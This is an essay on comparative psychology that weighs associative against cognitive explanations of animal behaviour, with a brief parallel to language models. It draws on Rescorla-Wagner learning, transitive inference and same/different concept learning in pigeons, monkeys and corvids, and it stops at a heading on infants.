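# Mixed and graded competence: between rich and lean explanations of animal and AI behaviour

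## Rich and lean explanations, and the possibilities between them

Comparative psychologists study how different animal species learn, remember and solve problems. They cannot ask an animal how it reached an answer, so they infer the process from its behaviour, and they have disagreed for well over a century about how much to infer. A rich explanation credits the animal with reasoning, concepts or abstract rules. A lean explanation attributes the same behaviour to learned associations, surface cues (features that happen to accompany the right answer) or recall of past cases. An animal may also use one procedure on some problems and a different one on the rest, or have a rule that is only partly general, though researchers often treat rich and lean explanations as the only two options.

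### Associative learning

In associative learning, experience of how events or actions go together strengthens or weakens the links between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* recounts the standard example, from the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov. A dog salivates at the taste of food without having to learn to. After Pavlov had paired a musical note with food often enough, the note alone made the dog salivate. For this, the dog needs only a strong enough link between the note and food, and need not have any idea why one follows the other.

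Psychologists call this Pavlovian learning when the link joins two events, and instrumental learning when it joins an action to what follows it, as when a rat presses a lever and food arrives. In both cases they have to show that the pairing caused the change in behaviour, because an animal may also change its behaviour just from repeated exposure to the same lights and sounds. Heyes (2011) describes the usual control in *Simple Minds*. One group of animals gets flashes of light paired with food pellets, while a second group gets the same number of each at unrelated times. If only the first group comes to respond to the light, the pairing is responsible.

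Most current theories add that the animal learns from surprise. In the model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, the strength V of the link between a cue and an outcome changes on each trial by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here α and β are learning rates that depend on the cue and the outcome, λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, and ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, in effect how strongly the animal expects the outcome. When food is unexpected, the bracket is large and the link grows. When expected food does not come, λ is zero, the bracket turns negative and the link weakens.

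One consequence is blocking. Once a light fully predicts food, a tone added to the light gains almost no strength, because the bracket is already close to zero. Heyes cites an experiment in which rats had to find a hidden platform in a swimming pool. Rats that had first learned to find the platform by a sphere attached to it later learned very little about its position relative to the objects around the pool. An animal that ignores redundant information can look rather discerning, but a one-line equation is enough to account for the effect. Lean explanations can therefore account for more behaviour than the picture of a drooling dog suggests. Heyes also reviews evidence of associative learning in fish, reptiles, honeybees, snails and flatworms, and in people, whose efficiency at such learning helps to predict their scores on intelligence tests.

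### Cognitive explanations

A rich explanation is usually a cognitive one, which attributes behaviour to a process that applies rules to internal representations (mental states that stand for things in the world). The philosopher Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’*, finds that psychologists identify such processes in two ways. Some ask whether the model that best describes the process is made up of rules and propositions or only of links and nodes. Others ask whether the animal's behaviour shows that it can use what it knows flexibly in new circumstances.

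Buckner discusses an example of flexible behaviour from Emil Menzel's work with chimpanzees in the 1970s. Experimenters carried a chimpanzee around an enclosure on a path that repeatedly crossed itself, hiding food in 18 places along the way. If the animal had learned only to link each place to the next, it should have retraced the path once it was free. Instead, the chimpanzees tended to collect the food by efficient routes they had never travelled. A mental map of the enclosure would allow this, and Buckner reports that simple conditioning could not explain it.

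Many experiments are less conclusive. Victoria Horner and colleagues let six female chimpanzees pick plastic tokens of two colours from a bucket. The first colour earned a slice of banana each for the chooser and a partner in the next enclosure, while the second earned one for the chooser alone. The choosers picked the first colour significantly more often than the second, but chose at random when the next enclosure was empty. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others.

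Heyes noticed that the banana was wrapped in paper that rustled loudly when the animals opened it. Since the rustle came just before the taste of banana, the sound could have become rewarding too. A token that fed both animals produced two rustles instead of one, so instrumental learning would favour that colour whether or not the chooser cared about her partner. The lean explanation also fits the control trials, because there was no second rustle when nobody was next door. Heyes claims only that the experiment did not test this possibility. One way to test it would be to wrap the partner's banana in something silent. A chooser who cares about her partner should still prefer the colour that feeds both, while one who likes the rustle should lose the preference.

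### Morgan's Canon

When two explanations fit the same behaviour, many researchers have relied on Morgan's Canon, a principle that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set out in 1894. Under this principle, we must not explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if one lower in "the psychological scale" is enough. For example, Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog seemed to understand how the latch worked, but it had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat what had let it out.

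Psychologists commonly place associative learning low on Morgan's scale and reasoning high, so the Canon has favoured lean explanations. That caution would sometimes have served the field well. In the 1970s several teams reported that apes had learned sign language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed his recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without knowing it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, most of them repetitions of "give", "orange", "eat" and "me". Terrace proposed that Nim had learned something much simpler than grammar: a flurry of signs for the things he wanted made them come sooner.

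It is less clear why we should prefer the lower explanation by default. One common reason is its simplicity, but Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Simplicity also depends on what one counts. Beckers, De Houwer and Dwyer (2016), in *Reasoning Versus Association in Animal Cognition*, point out that association alone cannot explain human learning. A theorist can then use a lean theory for all other mammals and a separate one for people, or one richer theory for them all, and it is hard to say which is simpler. Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, quotes another wording of the Canon, which applies only where the lower process can "fairly" explain the activity, and argues that later writers have misunderstood the principle and applied it too broadly.

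In a more modest defence, Buckner argues that associative learning occurs in almost every animal tested, so experimenters should check for it first, as any scientist checks for a common cause before proposing a rare one. Heyes reaches a similar position from the other side of the debate, holding that associative learning is always a possible explanation but should never be accepted by default. Practising scientists may be less attached to the dichotomy than the published debate suggests. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues found that respondents do not seem to read the Canon as a rule about association and cognition.

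### Transfer tests

To avoid relying on default preferences, an experimenter needs a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. Buckner borrows a definition from the philosopher Elliott Sober, by which one process is higher than another if it can produce every behaviour the other can, and some further ones. The experimenter should therefore test the animal where only those further behaviours will succeed.

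A transfer test does this with new items (single problems or questions put to the subject) that share the structure of the training items but not their surface features. Suppose a pigeon sees a sample picture and then two more, and gets grain for pecking the one that matches the sample. After many trials with the same few pictures, the pigeon is nearly always right. It may have learned separately what to peck in each display, or it may have learned to choose whichever picture matches. The experimenter then shows it pictures it has never seen. The pigeon has no links to these pictures yet, but if it has learned a matching rule, it can apply the rule at once. The first few trials matter most, because each reward with the new pictures starts to build new links.

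An animal may respond to a new item as it did to an old one simply because the two are similar. A more careful design uses a case where following the rule and going by resemblance lead to different responses. Suppose a light alone or a tone alone brings food, but the two together bring nothing. A click alone or a smell alone also brings food, and the animal is then tested with the click and the smell together. If it has learned that a combination reverses the outcome of its parts, it should expect nothing, but if it goes by resemblance, it should expect food, because the click and the smell each brought food before.

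A transfer test of this kind is good evidence about the particular processes that the experimenter compared, but people tend to draw conclusions that it doesn't support. When an animal passes, they tend to argue that either simple association or human-like reasoning produced the behaviour, that simple association could not have, and that the animal therefore reasons as we do. When an animal fails, they tend to argue that an animal that understood the rule would have applied it to the new items, so this one had only associations.

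Both arguments assume that there are only two candidate explanations. Beckers and colleagues observe that "associative" is often shorthand for a whole class of models of varying complexity, so an experiment that rules out one model may not rule out the others. Even if it ruled out the whole class, human reasoning would not be the only remaining explanation. A failure is just as hard to interpret. The pigeon may have a matching rule that works only for certain kinds of pictures, or it may have the full rule but be distracted by the novelty of the pictures. Some philosophers also deny that associative and cognitive explanations of the same behaviour have to compete.

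The debate about AI models takes the same form, with "reasoning" and "memorisation" as the two options. When a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) solves a set of problems, some researchers credit it with reasoning. If it then does worse on reworded versions, others conclude that it had only memorised.

### Five readings of one score

Suppose a subject sees 100 pairs of pictures, has to respond "same" or "different" to each, and gets 70 right. Guessing would give about 50 right answers and would reach 70 less than once in ten thousand tests, so the subject is almost certainly doing something systematic. But we can't tell what it is doing from the score alone. The score could arise in at least five ways, which differ in the strategy or strategies the subject uses. A strategy is a procedure for producing an answer, and knowing the strategy lets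 us predict which items the subject will solve and which errors it will make.

1. One process that fits both descriptions. A single process produces the answers, and a model made of links and a model made of rules both describe it correctly. This reading predicts that the two models agree on every success and every error, so the answers favour neither. It can be true together with any of the other four, because it concerns how to describe a process and not how many processes there are.

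2. Switching between strategies. The subject uses one strategy on some items and another on the rest, which is one form of mixed competence. It might recall the answer to 40 familiar pairs and respond "same" to any new pair that shares a colour. This reading predicts that each answer, right or wrong, is one that a single strategy would give: here, all 30 errors would fall on new pairs of different pictures that share a colour.

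3. Combining strategies within an answer. Two strategies bear on the same answer, which is the other form of mixed competence. A memory of similar pairs may pull towards "same" while a comparison of the two pictures pulls towards "different". This reading predicts many successes where the strategies agree and more errors where they conflict, with the answers to conflicting items shifting by degrees as one influence grows stronger.

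4. A rule of limited scope. The subject has one rule that is more general than its training cases but narrower than the full concept. This is partial abstraction, a form of graded competence, meaning a single ability that is present to a degree. The subject might compare any two photographs, including new ones, but not line drawings. This reading predicts success on new and old items inside a boundary and failure or guesswork outside it.

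5. A full rule carried out with slips. The rule covers every item, but lapses of attention or memory spoil some of the answers. This reading predicts errors on all kinds of item, more of them where an item takes more steps, and often a correct answer when the subject tries the same item again. The slips need not be frequent: if each item takes five steps and each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 70 per cent of the answers come out right.

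## Why an associative and a cognitive explanation can both be true

Experimenters who try to rule out associative learning before they credit an animal with reasoning usually assume that a process cannot be both associative and cognitive. Buckner argues that if this is true, and associative models will eventually explain every behaviour, then cognition has nothing left to explain. Anyone who believes in cognition only because it explains behaviour must then conclude that it probably doesn't exist.

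Few psychologists want to accept this conclusion, but the premise about associative models is plausible. Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond, critics of such models, complained in 2009 that it is hard to produce data that no variant can explain. They avoid the conclusion by arguing that there is little evidence for a process that only forms links, even in simple conditioning. Buckner avoids it by claiming that "associative" changes meaning halfway through the argument.

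His argument is about a single process that two models describe correctly. An animal might also have two separate processes, such as a habit and a rule that compete to control its behaviour, but that would need its own evidence.

### Two meanings of "associative"

The word "associative" can describe a process in an animal's brain or a psychologist's model of that process. Buckner compares models to photographs. A black-and-white photograph doesn't show that the person in it is grey. Likewise, drawing a process as nodes and links doesn't show that the animal can only form simple links. The Rescorla-Wagner equation is a textbook associative model, yet in 1987 Shanks and Pearson wrote it as a set of rules in the programming language Prolog. Since the two versions make the same predictions, no experiment on behaviour could favour one over the other.

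Transitive inference is a harder case. It is the ability to work out, from "A beats B" and "B beats C", that A beats C. In the standard animal test, experimenters use rewards to train an animal to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The animal then sees B and D together for the first time. Choosing B and choosing D have each earned a reward half the time, so an animal that had learned only how often each item is rewarded should have no preference. Monkeys, rats and pigeons nevertheless choose B.

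In 1991, von Fersen and colleagues proposed an associative explanation they called value transfer, in which an item gains some value from the items that appear beside it. B has appeared beside A, which is always rewarded, while D has appeared beside E, which is never rewarded. As a simplified example, suppose each item gains a fifth of its partners' average reward rate.

| Item | Own reward rate | Partners' average rate | Total value |
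|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

An animal that always picks the item with the higher value will choose B over D, and so will an animal that has arranged the five items in a mental list and picks whichever is higher on it. But the values also form a list of the items in order, so it is hard to say what the second animal has that the first lacks.

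Buckner raises this problem for a more detailed model by Frank, Rudy and O'Reilly. In their model, the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, stores items with the other items they appeared beside, and in effect builds up a ranking. Frank and colleagues presented the model as an alternative to inference, but it could equally describe how a brain carries out the inference.

### Levels of explanation

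Blaisdell and Weiss (2011), in *The Interface between Learning and Cognition*, suggest that the associative and cognitive frameworks may explain the same behaviour at different levels, like descriptions of a computer's hardware and software. An engineer can explain why a computer printed a certain number by tracing the current through its circuits or by following the steps of its program, and neither explanation refutes the other. The program is more useful for predicting what the computer will do with a new input, and the circuit diagram for predicting what will happen if someone cuts a wire.

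Explanations at the same level can still compete. Blaisdell and Weiss describe experiments on rats whose spinal cords had no connection to the brain. Experimenters repeatedly touched a rat's leg and then shocked the leg, which increased the rat's tolerance of pain in a later test. It looked as if the spinal cord had learned to link the touch to the shock. Jim Grau, one of the researchers, argued that the shock more likely just stopped the cord from getting used to the touch. Both are claims about what happened in the cord, so assigning them to different levels would not settle which one is right.

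The levels argument therefore shows only that an associative and a cognitive explanation *can* both be true. For any given pair, researchers still have to show how the associative links would carry out the cognitive rule, as the table of values does for the ranking.

A cognitive description is also useful only if it adds to our understanding. Blaisdell and Weiss doubt that it does in experiments on whether animals attribute thoughts to others. They argue that an animal expert at predicting what others will do from their past actions would produce all the same results, so crediting it with ideas about other minds adds nothing. In other cases they expect the cognitive description to be better, because the associative model needs so many additions to fit the data that a rule becomes the simpler explanation.

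### Associative learning as an effect

De Houwer and Hughes (2015), in *Associative Learning as Higher Order Cognition*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They define associative learning as an effect, a change in behaviour that occurs because events were paired. Pavlov's dog shows the effect when it salivates at the note. The definition leaves open whether the dog formed a link between the note and food or a proposition such as "the note predicts food".

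A proposition specifies how two things are related, which an associative link does not. "Substance X causes cancer" and "substance X is an effect of cancer" connect the same two ideas, but only the first would give a doctor a reason to filter X out of the blood. A proposition can also be true or false, so a person can infer new propositions from it.

The two accounts explain blocking differently. In the associative account, an outcome that one cue already predicts is not surprising, so nothing is learned about an added cue. De Houwer and Hughes describe how a person could get the same result by reasoning. Suppose substance A is always followed by an illness, and A and X together are followed by exactly the same illness. If X were also a cause, the illness should be worse or more frequent when both are present, so X is probably not a cause.

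This reasoning works only if the substances are possible causes. An illness can have two effects, so if A and X are possible effects, there is no reason to dismiss X. Waldmann and Holyoak tested this in 1992 by telling some participants that the cues were possible causes and others that they were possible effects. Blocking was weaker among those who thought of the cues as effects. The Rescorla-Wagner equation has no term for the direction of causation, so it doesn't predict this difference by itself.

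This is good evidence that people's beliefs about causes can affect how they learn from pairings, though De Houwer and Hughes also cite dissenting work. It is weaker evidence about animals, because an experimenter cannot tell an animal that a light is a cause or an effect.

De Houwer and Hughes make associative learning compatible with reasoning partly by definition. If "associative learning" instead means a mechanism that forms bare links, their propositional account is a rival to it. Even then, they allow that someone might build a network of links whose content is propositional, including how the events are related.

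### Cognition as a cluster of properties

Some recent models are hard to classify even when we know exactly how they work. Suppose animals get food after a light and a tone together, and later after the light alone. They then respond less to the tone, although they did not hear it while they were learning about the light. This effect, called backward blocking, looks as if the animals reasoned that the light was enough to bring food, so the tone was probably irrelevant. Earlier associative models could not produce it because they changed only the links of cues that were present on the trial.

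Associative theorists adjusted their models, using the fact that the light and the tone had once appeared together. Other researchers then found the effect with two cues that had never appeared together, a click and a light. The click and a tone bring food, the tone and the light bring food, and then the light alone brings nothing. The tone must therefore have brought the food, so the click probably did nothing, and animals do respond less to the click.

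The extended comparator hypothesis of Denniston and colleagues (2001) explains this associatively too. When the click sounds, the animal compares the click's link to food with that of the tone, which used to accompany the click. It also compares the tone's link with the light's. Because the light now predicts food poorly, the tone's link seems strong by comparison, which makes the click's seem weak.

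Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *Causal Cognition in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, observed that this model meets the usual criteria for both association and cognition. It links events that occurred close together, but processes those links in a structured way when the animal has to respond. After reviewing experiments on causal learning more widely, they concluded that the results fit neither the traditional associative account nor the traditional inferential one.

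That conclusion supports compatibility less than it may seem to. If both traditional accounts are wrong about the results, it doesn't help that they could both have been true. Compatibility is more useful for the newer models, which have features of both accounts.

Buckner, in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, offers a way to classify them. He collected the abilities that comparative psychologists actually test for when they want to know whether a process is cognitive, and arrived at eight:

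- responding differently to the same cue in different contexts
- learning new problems quickly
- sorting things into classes with firm boundaries
- learning abstract relations
- combining information from several senses
- stopping or reversing a response when circumstances change
- arranging items in an order
- forming expectations about complex regularities

A vervet monkey that hears the alarm call for an eagle runs out of the tree if it is in the treetops but hides deeper if it is in the bushes, so the call does not trigger a fixed response. Pigeons can learn a firm boundary between triangles and other shapes. Watanabe found that pigeons trained with a single triangle responded less and less as new shapes looked less like it, but pigeons trained with many triangles responded at a high rate until the shapes stopped being triangles, when the rate dropped sharply.

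A process can be cognitive without having all eight properties, but one or two are not enough. Many animals learn to avoid a food after a single bout of sickness. This learning is quick, but it works mainly for tastes and nausea, and the animal cannot readily suppress it, so Buckner does not count it as cognitive.

Buckner compares cognition to metal. Metals tend to be shiny, dense, solid at room temperature and good at conducting electricity, because their atoms share outer electrons in a similar way. They have these properties to different degrees, and mercury is a metal even though it is liquid at room temperature. Likewise, a process could have some of the properties of cognition and not others, or have one of them only weakly. Buckner suggests that octopuses and insects may turn out to be lasting borderline cases.

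The comparison depends on the eight properties having a common cause, as the properties of metals do. Buckner cites a review by Lefebvre and Sol, who found that tool use, innovation, imitation and reversal learning are correlated across many species of birds and mammals. He admits that this evidence is inconclusive, because separate mechanisms could have evolved together. He considers two candidates for a shared mechanism: the hippocampus and surrounding regions, and a pattern of connections across the whole brain. Neuroscientists measure such patterns on a continuous scale, so if the second candidate is right, there may be no sharp boundary between cognitive and non-cognitive processes.

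If there is such a mechanism, it is more useful to ask whether animals capable of transitive inference also have the other abilities in the cluster than to ask whether the model of transitive inference has links. The model by Frank and colleagues relies on storing items together with their partners, and Buckner expects an animal that can do this to have many of the other abilities. If so, the model describes a cognitive process at a lower level. If the animals could rank the items in this one task but had none of the other abilities, the deflationary reading would be more plausible.

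### Unlimited associative learning and the trap-tube

In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Marta Halina applies a powerful form of associative learning to experiments on causal reasoning. Simona Ginsburg, Eva Jablonka and others call this form unlimited associative learning. An animal capable of it can learn about new combinations of cues and actions, link events separated in time, and build on what it has already learned. Ginsburg and Jablonka believe that almost all vertebrates have this ability.

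Halina's main example is a 2006 study by Amanda Seed and colleagues on rooks, birds of the crow family. Each bird had to get food out of a transparent tube without letting it fall into a trap. The tube also contained a harmless decoy that looked like a trap. In one version the food could slide over the decoy, and in another it fell through and the bird could collect it. Seven of the eight rooks learned the version they started with, and all seven then solved the other version.

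The birds might still have learned to avoid the black disc at the bottom of the working trap, since both versions had one. Seed and colleagues therefore made two more tubes. The former decoys became working traps, and no single visual cue would give the right answer in both tubes. Only one bird, Guillem, solved both. The researchers tentatively suggested that he might understand the unseen causes at work.

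According to Halina, unlimited associative learning could also explain Guillem's success. In the version she discusses, an animal constantly predicts what it will sense next and learns when its predictions fail. It learns more from reliable signals than from noisy ones. Young rooks spend much of their time handling objects, and they find that barriers come in many colours, but that solid things never pass through each other and unsupported things always fall. A rook should therefore learn about solidity and support more readily than about colours or black discs, and should be able to use what it has learned in a tube that looks new. This account would still have to explain why the other six birds failed.

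I would expect many readers to find that this sounds like causal knowledge under another name.

 

Halina treats unlimited associative learning as an alternative to causal reasoning, and does not compare it with theories on which animals learn causal models by prediction. But a bird that expects food to drop through a gap because unsupported things have always dropped has learned something true about how the tube works. It learned this from events that occurred together, and can apply what it learned to new tubes. Both the associative and the causal description could fit Guillem, though the success of one bird in seven is weak evidence for either.

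Halina thinks that researchers should stop treating associative learning as a null hypothesis, a default that stands until the data reject it, rather than look for harder tests that unlimited associative learning could not pass. In statistics, a null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect. But "the rook learned by association" is a claim about what caused the rook's behaviour, so it needs as much support as any other claim.

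Halina grants that if a rook's evolutionary relatives have unlimited associative learning, the rook probably has it too, whereas we lack similar evidence for causal reasoning. That might favour the associative explanation if there were only two to choose from, but there may be many more. Seed and colleagues suggested that the rook Guillem might reason about solidity but not about gravity, and Starzak and Gray describe causal cognition along several dimensions. Halina therefore recommends that researchers consider more hypotheses, including hybrids in which associative learning supplies the causal information that an animal reasons with.

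### Whether compatibility empties the debate

If a sufficiently complex associative process counts as cognitive, there may seem to be nothing left to argue about, since one psychologist could describe any animal behaviour in terms of associative links, another could describe it in terms of rules, and both could be right.

Buckner replies that only some associative processes are cognitive. Learned taste aversion has too few of the eight properties, and a reflex has fewer still. He also wants to limit what we may call associative. A large enough network of links could learn almost anything with unlimited time and ideal training, so we learn little about animals from its success. The network should have a biologically realistic structure and learn from the kind of experience an animal could have. Under these limits, there are still real questions about which abilities an animal has and whether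 they depend on the same mechanism. The limits don't settle every borderline case, and in some cases whether to use the word "cognitive" may well be a matter of convenience.

Explanations that researchers construct after seeing the results raise a related worry. Beckers and colleagues report that the psychologist Daniel Hanus argued in 2016 that we should prefer an associative explanation only if it gives a clear and precise prediction. Buckner describes how psychologists design a test to separate one associative model from one cognitive model, and someone later modifies the associative model so that it passes, then claims that the ability was never cognitive. But the test was meant only to separate the two original models, so passing it may mean little once one of them has changed.

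Beckers and colleagues accept that prediction matters but point out that cognitive explanations can be just as flexible after the fact. If a rook fails with a new tube, a defender of causal reasoning can say that the bird was distracted or found the task unnatural. They add that a theory can predict a result that its rival explains only later and still be wrong. Halina's account of Guillem is also open to Hanus's complaint, since she gave it long after the experiment. But it does lead to a further prediction, that rooks will learn rules based on solidity and support faster than rules based on arbitrary cues.

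Associative learning is still a possible hypothesis given all this. Beckers and colleagues cite Anthony Dickinson's 2012 argument that complex behaviour does not by itself rule out associative principles. An associative hypothesis can also be specific enough to test, as Heyes's explanation of the chimpanzees' token choices was. A liking for the rustle and concern for the partner cannot each fully explain those choices, however we define "cognitive".

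Beckers and colleagues conclude that associative and inferential theories are both too broad for a few experiments to refute, and that researchers should compare specified models one at a time. They cite Dwyer and Waldmann as an example, who planned experiments on how rats represent the absence of a cue. Dwyer and Waldmann wanted to test one feature of one inferential model, its treatment of uncertainty, against particular associative models.

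Research on transitive inference already includes a comparison of this kind. Van Elzakker, O'Reilly and Rudy trained animals on six items, A to F, and found that they preferred B over E much more strongly than B over D. A mental list predicts this difference if items far apart on the list are easier to tell apart than neighbours, but a bare rule to pick the higher item does not.

But the preference for B over E in the six-item series was almost identical to the preference for B over D in the five-item series. The list model predicts some difference, because on an evenly spaced list of fixed length, B and E are three of five steps apart in the longer series, or 0.6 of the list, while B and D are two of four steps apart in the shorter one, or 0.5. It also has to account for a 30 per cent difference in response time to the pair B and D between the two series, where the distance also changes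 by 0.1, from 0.5 in the shorter series to 0.4 in the longer one.

The simplified value-transfer calculation fits this result better. With a sixth item added, B and E differ in value by 0.10, as B and D did in the five-item series, and B and D now differ by only 0.05. The result is evidence against an evenly spaced mental list, but not against the idea that the animals had ranked the items, because the values that predict their choices amount to a ranking.

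## Knowledge that generalises only part of the way

In the experiments on transitive inference, the animals had seen every item before the test. When animals are tested on items they have never seen, their knowledge often generalises only part of the way. A single pass-or-fail test cannot show this graded competence, so the best evidence comes from experiments that measured how an ability grew.

### Same/different learning in monkeys and birds

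Anthony Wright, Jeffrey Katz and their colleagues trained monkeys and pigeons to judge whether two pictures were the same. Katz, Wright and Bodily describe the procedure in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* (2007). The animal saw two pictures, one above the other, and a white rectangle. It earned a reward by touching or pecking the lower picture if the two pictures were the same, or the rectangle if they were different. Training began with eight pictures, which make 64 pairs, 8 of them "same" and 56 "different". Half the trials showed "same" pairs, so an animal could not do well by always choosing the rectangle.

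Once an animal had learned these pairs, the researchers tested it with new pictures. They mixed ten new pairs into each of six 100-trial sessions and used each new picture only once so that the animal could not learn about it during the test. Then they doubled the training set to 16 pictures, retrained the animal, and repeated the process with each further doubling. They gave a transfer test after every set except the 16-picture one.

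After training with eight pictures, the monkeys and pigeons knew the training pairs but were guessing with new ones. As the set grew, their accuracy on new pairs rose until it equalled their accuracy on the training pairs. The researchers call this full concept learning. Wright and Kelly (2017), in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*, put accuracy on the training pairs at 80 to 85 per cent. The researchers later gave the same task to two species of the crow family, Clark's nutcrackers and black-billed magpies.

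| Species | Accuracy on new pairs after 8 pictures | Training set at which transfer was full |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 50% (chance) | 128 pictures |
| Capuchin monkey | 50% (chance) | 128 pictures |
| Pigeon | 50% (chance) | 256 pictures |
| Clark's nutcracker | 66% | 128 pictures |
| Black-billed magpie | above chance | 128 pictures |

*Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports that the birds' average accuracy on new pairs rose linearly with the logarithm of the set size. Each doubling of the set therefore raised accuracy by about the same amount, and the concept did not suddenly appear at any particular size. Individual birds may still have improved in jumps, because a group average can hide differences in how its members solve the task.

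Practice alone did not produce the improvement. Katz and colleagues kept some pigeons on the original eight pictures and gave them the same transfer tests at the same stages of training. These birds never transferred. A rhesus monkey treated the same way improved on the second and third tests but fell back to chance on the fourth.

The size of the first training set mattered too. In *Abstract-Concept Learning Carryover Effects from the Initial Training Set*, Nakamura, Wright and colleagues (2009) started one group of pigeons with 32 pictures. These birds learned the task as quickly as earlier pigeons that had started with eight, and transferred better than the earlier pigeons did once their training set had grown to 32. Starting with eight pictures may therefore have delayed the pigeons in the table, and the gap between them and the monkeys may be smaller than it looks.

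A researcher who tested these pigeons only after training with eight pictures would have concluded that pigeons cannot learn the concept, but testing only after 256 would have led to the opposite conclusion. Katz and colleagues think that small training sets explain many earlier claims that pigeons lack the concept.

### An index of partial transfer

A simple index expresses how far an ability extends to new items:

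index = (transfer − chance) / (baseline − chance)

Transfer is the accuracy on new items, baseline is the accuracy on training items, and chance is the accuracy expected from guessing. An index of 0 means no transfer and 1 means full transfer. If an animal scores 85 per cent on the training pairs and 67.5 per cent on new ones, and chance is 50 per cent, the index is (67.5 − 50) / (85 − 50), or 0.5. If the nutcrackers' baseline after eight pictures was also between 80 and 85 per cent, their index was about 0.5.

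The baseline matters because we cannot expect an animal to do better with new pictures than with familiar ones. An animal that scored 67.5 per cent on new pairs and only 70 per cent on the training pairs would have an index of 0.875. It would have learned the task badly, but nearly everything it had learned would apply to new pictures.

An index of 0.5 is harder to interpret. Suppose the animal knows the answer to some pairs and guesses on the rest. To score 85 per cent on the training pairs, it must know 70 per cent of them and guess correctly on half of the remaining 30 per cent. To score 67.5 per cent on the new pairs, it must know 35 per cent, half the proportion it knew in training. But an animal that compared the two pictures on every trial, but did so less reliably when they were new, could get the same scores.

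Katz and colleagues discuss a similar case, with a baseline of 90 per cent and transfer of 70 per cent. They point out that the animal might use the concept for some answers and similarity to trained pictures for others, or might use only one of the two throughout. They therefore accept only full transfer as firm evidence that a species can learn the concept. This standard is sensible for that purpose, but it leaves intermediate scores unexplained.

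The index is also imprecise for a single animal. With 60 new pairs, luck alone typically moves a score of 67.5 per cent by about six points either way, and the index by about 0.17. The index may also be too low. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review of pigeon cognition, notes that pigeons tend to be wary of new things and that their accuracy often drops at first when new stimuli appear. Some of the drop may therefore reflect surprise at the pictures rather than a limit on the rule.

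### Similarity to trained examples

A defender of a lean explanation can reply that partial transfer doesn't require a rule. An animal might learn the right response to each training pair, then respond to a new pair as it would to the trained pair that looks most like it. The more pairs it has learned, the more likely one of them is to be a close match. Transfer would then improve gradually as the training set grew, which is what happened.

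*Generalization hypothesis of abstract-concept learning* (2007) compares the similarity explanation with rule learning by how much training the animals needed. A set of *n* pictures makes *n*² pairs, so 8 pictures make 64 pairs and 128 make 16,384. An animal that learns pairs one by one should need more training as the set grows, while an animal that is learning a rule might need less. Wright and Kelly report that the monkeys and pigeons took 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn the first set and fewer to learn each later one. With 128 pictures, they reached the required accuracy without having seen most of the possible pairs. The 2007 analysis strongly favoured rule learning, even with the assumptions of the similarity explanation relaxed.

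Katz and colleagues also report that the animals' accuracy on new pairs had little or no correlation with people's judgements of how similar the new pictures were to the training ones. This is weaker evidence, because pigeons may not see similarity as people do. The researchers had also picked test pictures that looked unlike the training set, so similarity may have varied too little for a correlation to show up.

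A more direct test would use pictures for which the rule and similarity predict different responses. Suppose one of the training pictures was an apple, and the animal now sees two new pictures of two different apples. As a whole, this pair looks more like the trained pair of identical apples than like any trained pair of different pictures, so an animal that goes by similarity should respond "same", while one with the rule should respond "different". The experimenter would first have to check that the animal can tell the two new apples apart, because otherwise it would respond "same" under either explanation.

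An animal may learn a different rule from the one the experimenter had in mind. Katz and colleagues describe experiments by Michael Young, Edward Wasserman and others in which pigeons saw arrays of 16 icons that were all the same or all different. The pigeons then saw mixed arrays, and responded "different" less often as the variety of icons fell. When an array had only two icons, they either performed at chance or responded "same", even when the icons were different.

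Entropy, a measure of variety, can explain this result. When each kind of icon is equally common, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of kinds. An array of 16 different icons has an entropy of 4, two different icons have an entropy of 1, and identical icons have an entropy of 0. A pigeon that responds "different" to high entropy will therefore treat two different icons much as it treats identical ones. This rule is partly abstract because it can apply to icons the pigeon has never seen, but it is narrower than the human concept, in which two things are either different or not.

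Wright and Katz used only two pictures at a time to avoid this problem, but researchers still disagree about how to interpret full transfer in their task. *Learning same and different relations* (2021), a review of several species, concludes that many animals have a sense of similarity but that abstract representations of "same" and "different" are not widely shared. In a harder task, an animal must match pairs by the relation within each, so a pair of identical shapes goes with a new pair of identical shapes. Hooded crows and Amazon parrots have passed such tests, but Song (2024), in *Stimulus dependent emergence of understanding the same different concept in budgerigars*, notes that critics think a simpler perceptual rule might be enough to pass. An animal could therefore have an index of 1 on one task and a much lower index on the other.

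When transfer fails, researchers can also find out how narrow the animal's knowledge is. In a 1997 experiment that Katz and colleagues describe, Wright trained pigeons to choose whichever of two pictures matched a sample. The pictures were an apple, a duck and some grapes, and each pigeon was trained on only six of the 12 possible displays. A pigeon that had learned "if the sample is a duck, choose the duck" should have solved the other six. Pigeons that had pecked the sample once or not at all before choosing failed even these, so they had apparently learned what to do with each display as a whole. Other pigeons learned from the same three pictures but had to peck the sample 20 times. They transferred fully to pictures they had never seen, apparently because the extra pecks made them attend to the sample.

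### Infants and hidden objects

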